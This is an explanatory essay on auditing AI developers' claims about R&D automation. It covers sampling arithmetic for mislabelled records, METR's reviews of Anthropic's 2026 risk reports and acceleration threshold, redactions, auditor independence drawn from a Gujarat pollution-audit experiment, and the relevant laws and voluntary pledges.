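An auditor needs surprisingly few records to find out that mislabelling exists. If 5% of records are mislabelled, the chance that 60 randomly chosen records are all correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. A sample of 60 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mislabelled record. In general:

chance of at least one mislabelled record = 1 − (1 − share mislabelled)^(sample size)

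If only 1% of records are mislabelled, the auditor needs 299 for the same chance.

Measuring the distortion takes far more work, because mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 4% of all records are delegated work labelled as collaborative and 1% are the reverse. Then 5% of the labels are wrong, but the company's AI-led share is only three points too low.

| Aim, if 5% of records are mislabelled | Records needed |
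|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled record | About 60 |
| The share of mislabelled records, to within two points | About 460 |
| The share of mislabelled records, to within one point | About 1,800 |
| The net effect on the AI-led share, to within one point | About 1,900 |

With only 60 records, the auditor would expect to find three mistakes, and the estimate of their net effect would have a 95% margin of almost six points either way. The auditor would know that some labels were wrong but not whether the company had overstated or understated its AI's role. Even a sample of 60 with no mistakes would not clear the company. It would make an error rate above 5% unlikely, but a 4% rate in one direction could still move the company across a threshold.

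This arithmetic assumes that the auditor draws each record independently. If the auditor instead takes ten actions from each of six runs, and the company mislabels whole runs, the sample is effectively six runs, and the chance of finding a mistake falls from 95% to 26%.

### METR's review of the February risk report

No outside organisation has published a complete audit of an autonomy indicator, but METR's three examinations of Anthropic's claims about automated R&D in 2026 come closest. The first covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D.

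METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The case rested mainly on the staff survey whose design METR criticised, and only 16 employees took part. Even if all 16 had answered "no" to a question, up to 17% of a large workforce might still have answered "yes". METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR's broader objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could make research much faster while people still did part of it. That acceleration could add to the danger.

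METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. A company's conclusion can be right even when its published evidence is inadequate, so an auditor should report on the conclusion and the evidence separately.

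The updated review is more favourable and records no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it took account of changes that the company was expected to make to its report. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR had much more evidence in its second examination, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used for training, headcount, spending on running agents, code output and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. This let it compare several kinds of record that the company keeps for different purposes.

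Still, METR depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

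METR found that development was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and its size depends heavily on the method.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
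| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmarks with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the causes add together and the pace has doubled, development would be running at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's contribution. METR also says the estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

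These results concern speed, not autonomy. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The assessment therefore can't replace re-rating the tasks behind the claim that Claude leads 26% of the work.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold by July?

METR's other November publication reviewed the claims about automated R&D in Anthropic's August risk report. The dispute concerns an early-warning threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zinner describes in detail. An Anthropic model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, but nobody claims that any model can.

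Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects or observes a doubling in its pace, meaning as much progress in one year "as one would see in two years at baseline". The policy sets several conditions:

- The doubling must hold against both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
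- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

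METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

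Over a year, the gap between 1.97 and 2 amounts to 11 days of progress at the earlier pace, far less than the uncertainty in any of METR's estimates. The evidence and the statements also refer to different dates.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Cut-off date of Anthropic's August risk report | Acceleration below a factor of two |
| 15 July 2026 | METR's review of that report, published 5 November | Plausible that the models had crossed the threshold |
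| October 2026 | METR's assessment, published 5 November | Pace about twice that of the earlier period |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's amended IPO filing | Threshold met |

Anthropic's November decision does not show that its August statement was wrong. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. As Zinner notes, the company does not specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it.

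The disagreement also does not prove gaming. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, and Anthropic gave METR the private report that revealed how close the estimate was to 2. But the public wording hid this. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and a central estimate with a range would have been better still.

### What a reader can rely on despite the redactions

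METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence, including forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

One stated reason for the redactions is the risk of helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder McCandlish giving another, that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but the company that decides what to redact also has an interest in the report's conclusions, and readers cannot check whether each deletion was necessary.

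METR's work is not usually heavily redacted. The terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* allowed Anthropic to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly says otherwise.

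Some claims in the November assessment are more reliable than others. The published benchmark estimates all exceed one, but the lowest is only 1.1, so readers can be more confident that development has accelerated than that its pace has doubled. They have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. METR's finding that no major bottleneck is in sight deserves less weight, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in the result.

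METR's record gives some reason to trust it, because it criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and the company's public wording in November. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted report could provide a better reason by confirming or disputing the conclusions without disclosing the details. Mowshowitz favours the more forceful step of having Congress subpoena the evidence.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

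The best available evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued under the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technicians also did back-checks, repeating the measurements at randomly selected plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

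Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit, like the ambulance response times recorded at just under eight minutes. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

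AI audits have few of these features. Anthropic invited METR, rather than being assigned an auditor at random. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill to get access. No common pool pays for AI audits, and no second auditor is known to have repeated any of METR's work at Anthropic.

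Back-checks would be the easiest feature to add. Suppose an auditor gets ten of 100 ratings badly wrong, through carelessness or to please the company. A second auditor who repeats 20 of the ratings at random has a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. The results would be harder to interpret than repeated pollution readings, because honest raters can disagree. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than adding back-checks, because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier laboratory and each company would have to trust all of them with its secrets.

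### What happens if a published figure is wrong

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The ban would cover a false autonomy figure only if it amounted to a statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Even the maximum fine for a single violation would do little to deter the company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $17 million from relabelling. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, but only from 2028.

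Securities law covers figures that a company gives investors, as it did in Presto's case. Before a company goes public, SEC staff can also ask it for evidence to support its business claims, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. They would not normally review a figure that appears only in a blog post.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for publishing a false figure.

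Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators and OpenAI's promise to match it are also voluntary. METR's 11-week assessment began before Anthropic's pledge and was separate from it. By early December, Anthropic was already working with evaluators who had access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Their access could make the audit described above possible if it extends to raw logs and the evaluators can publish their findings.

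On 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring such access. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the law would give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block training or deployment they considered too risky. Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. As of early December 2026 this was only a proposal, so evaluators still needed each company's consent.
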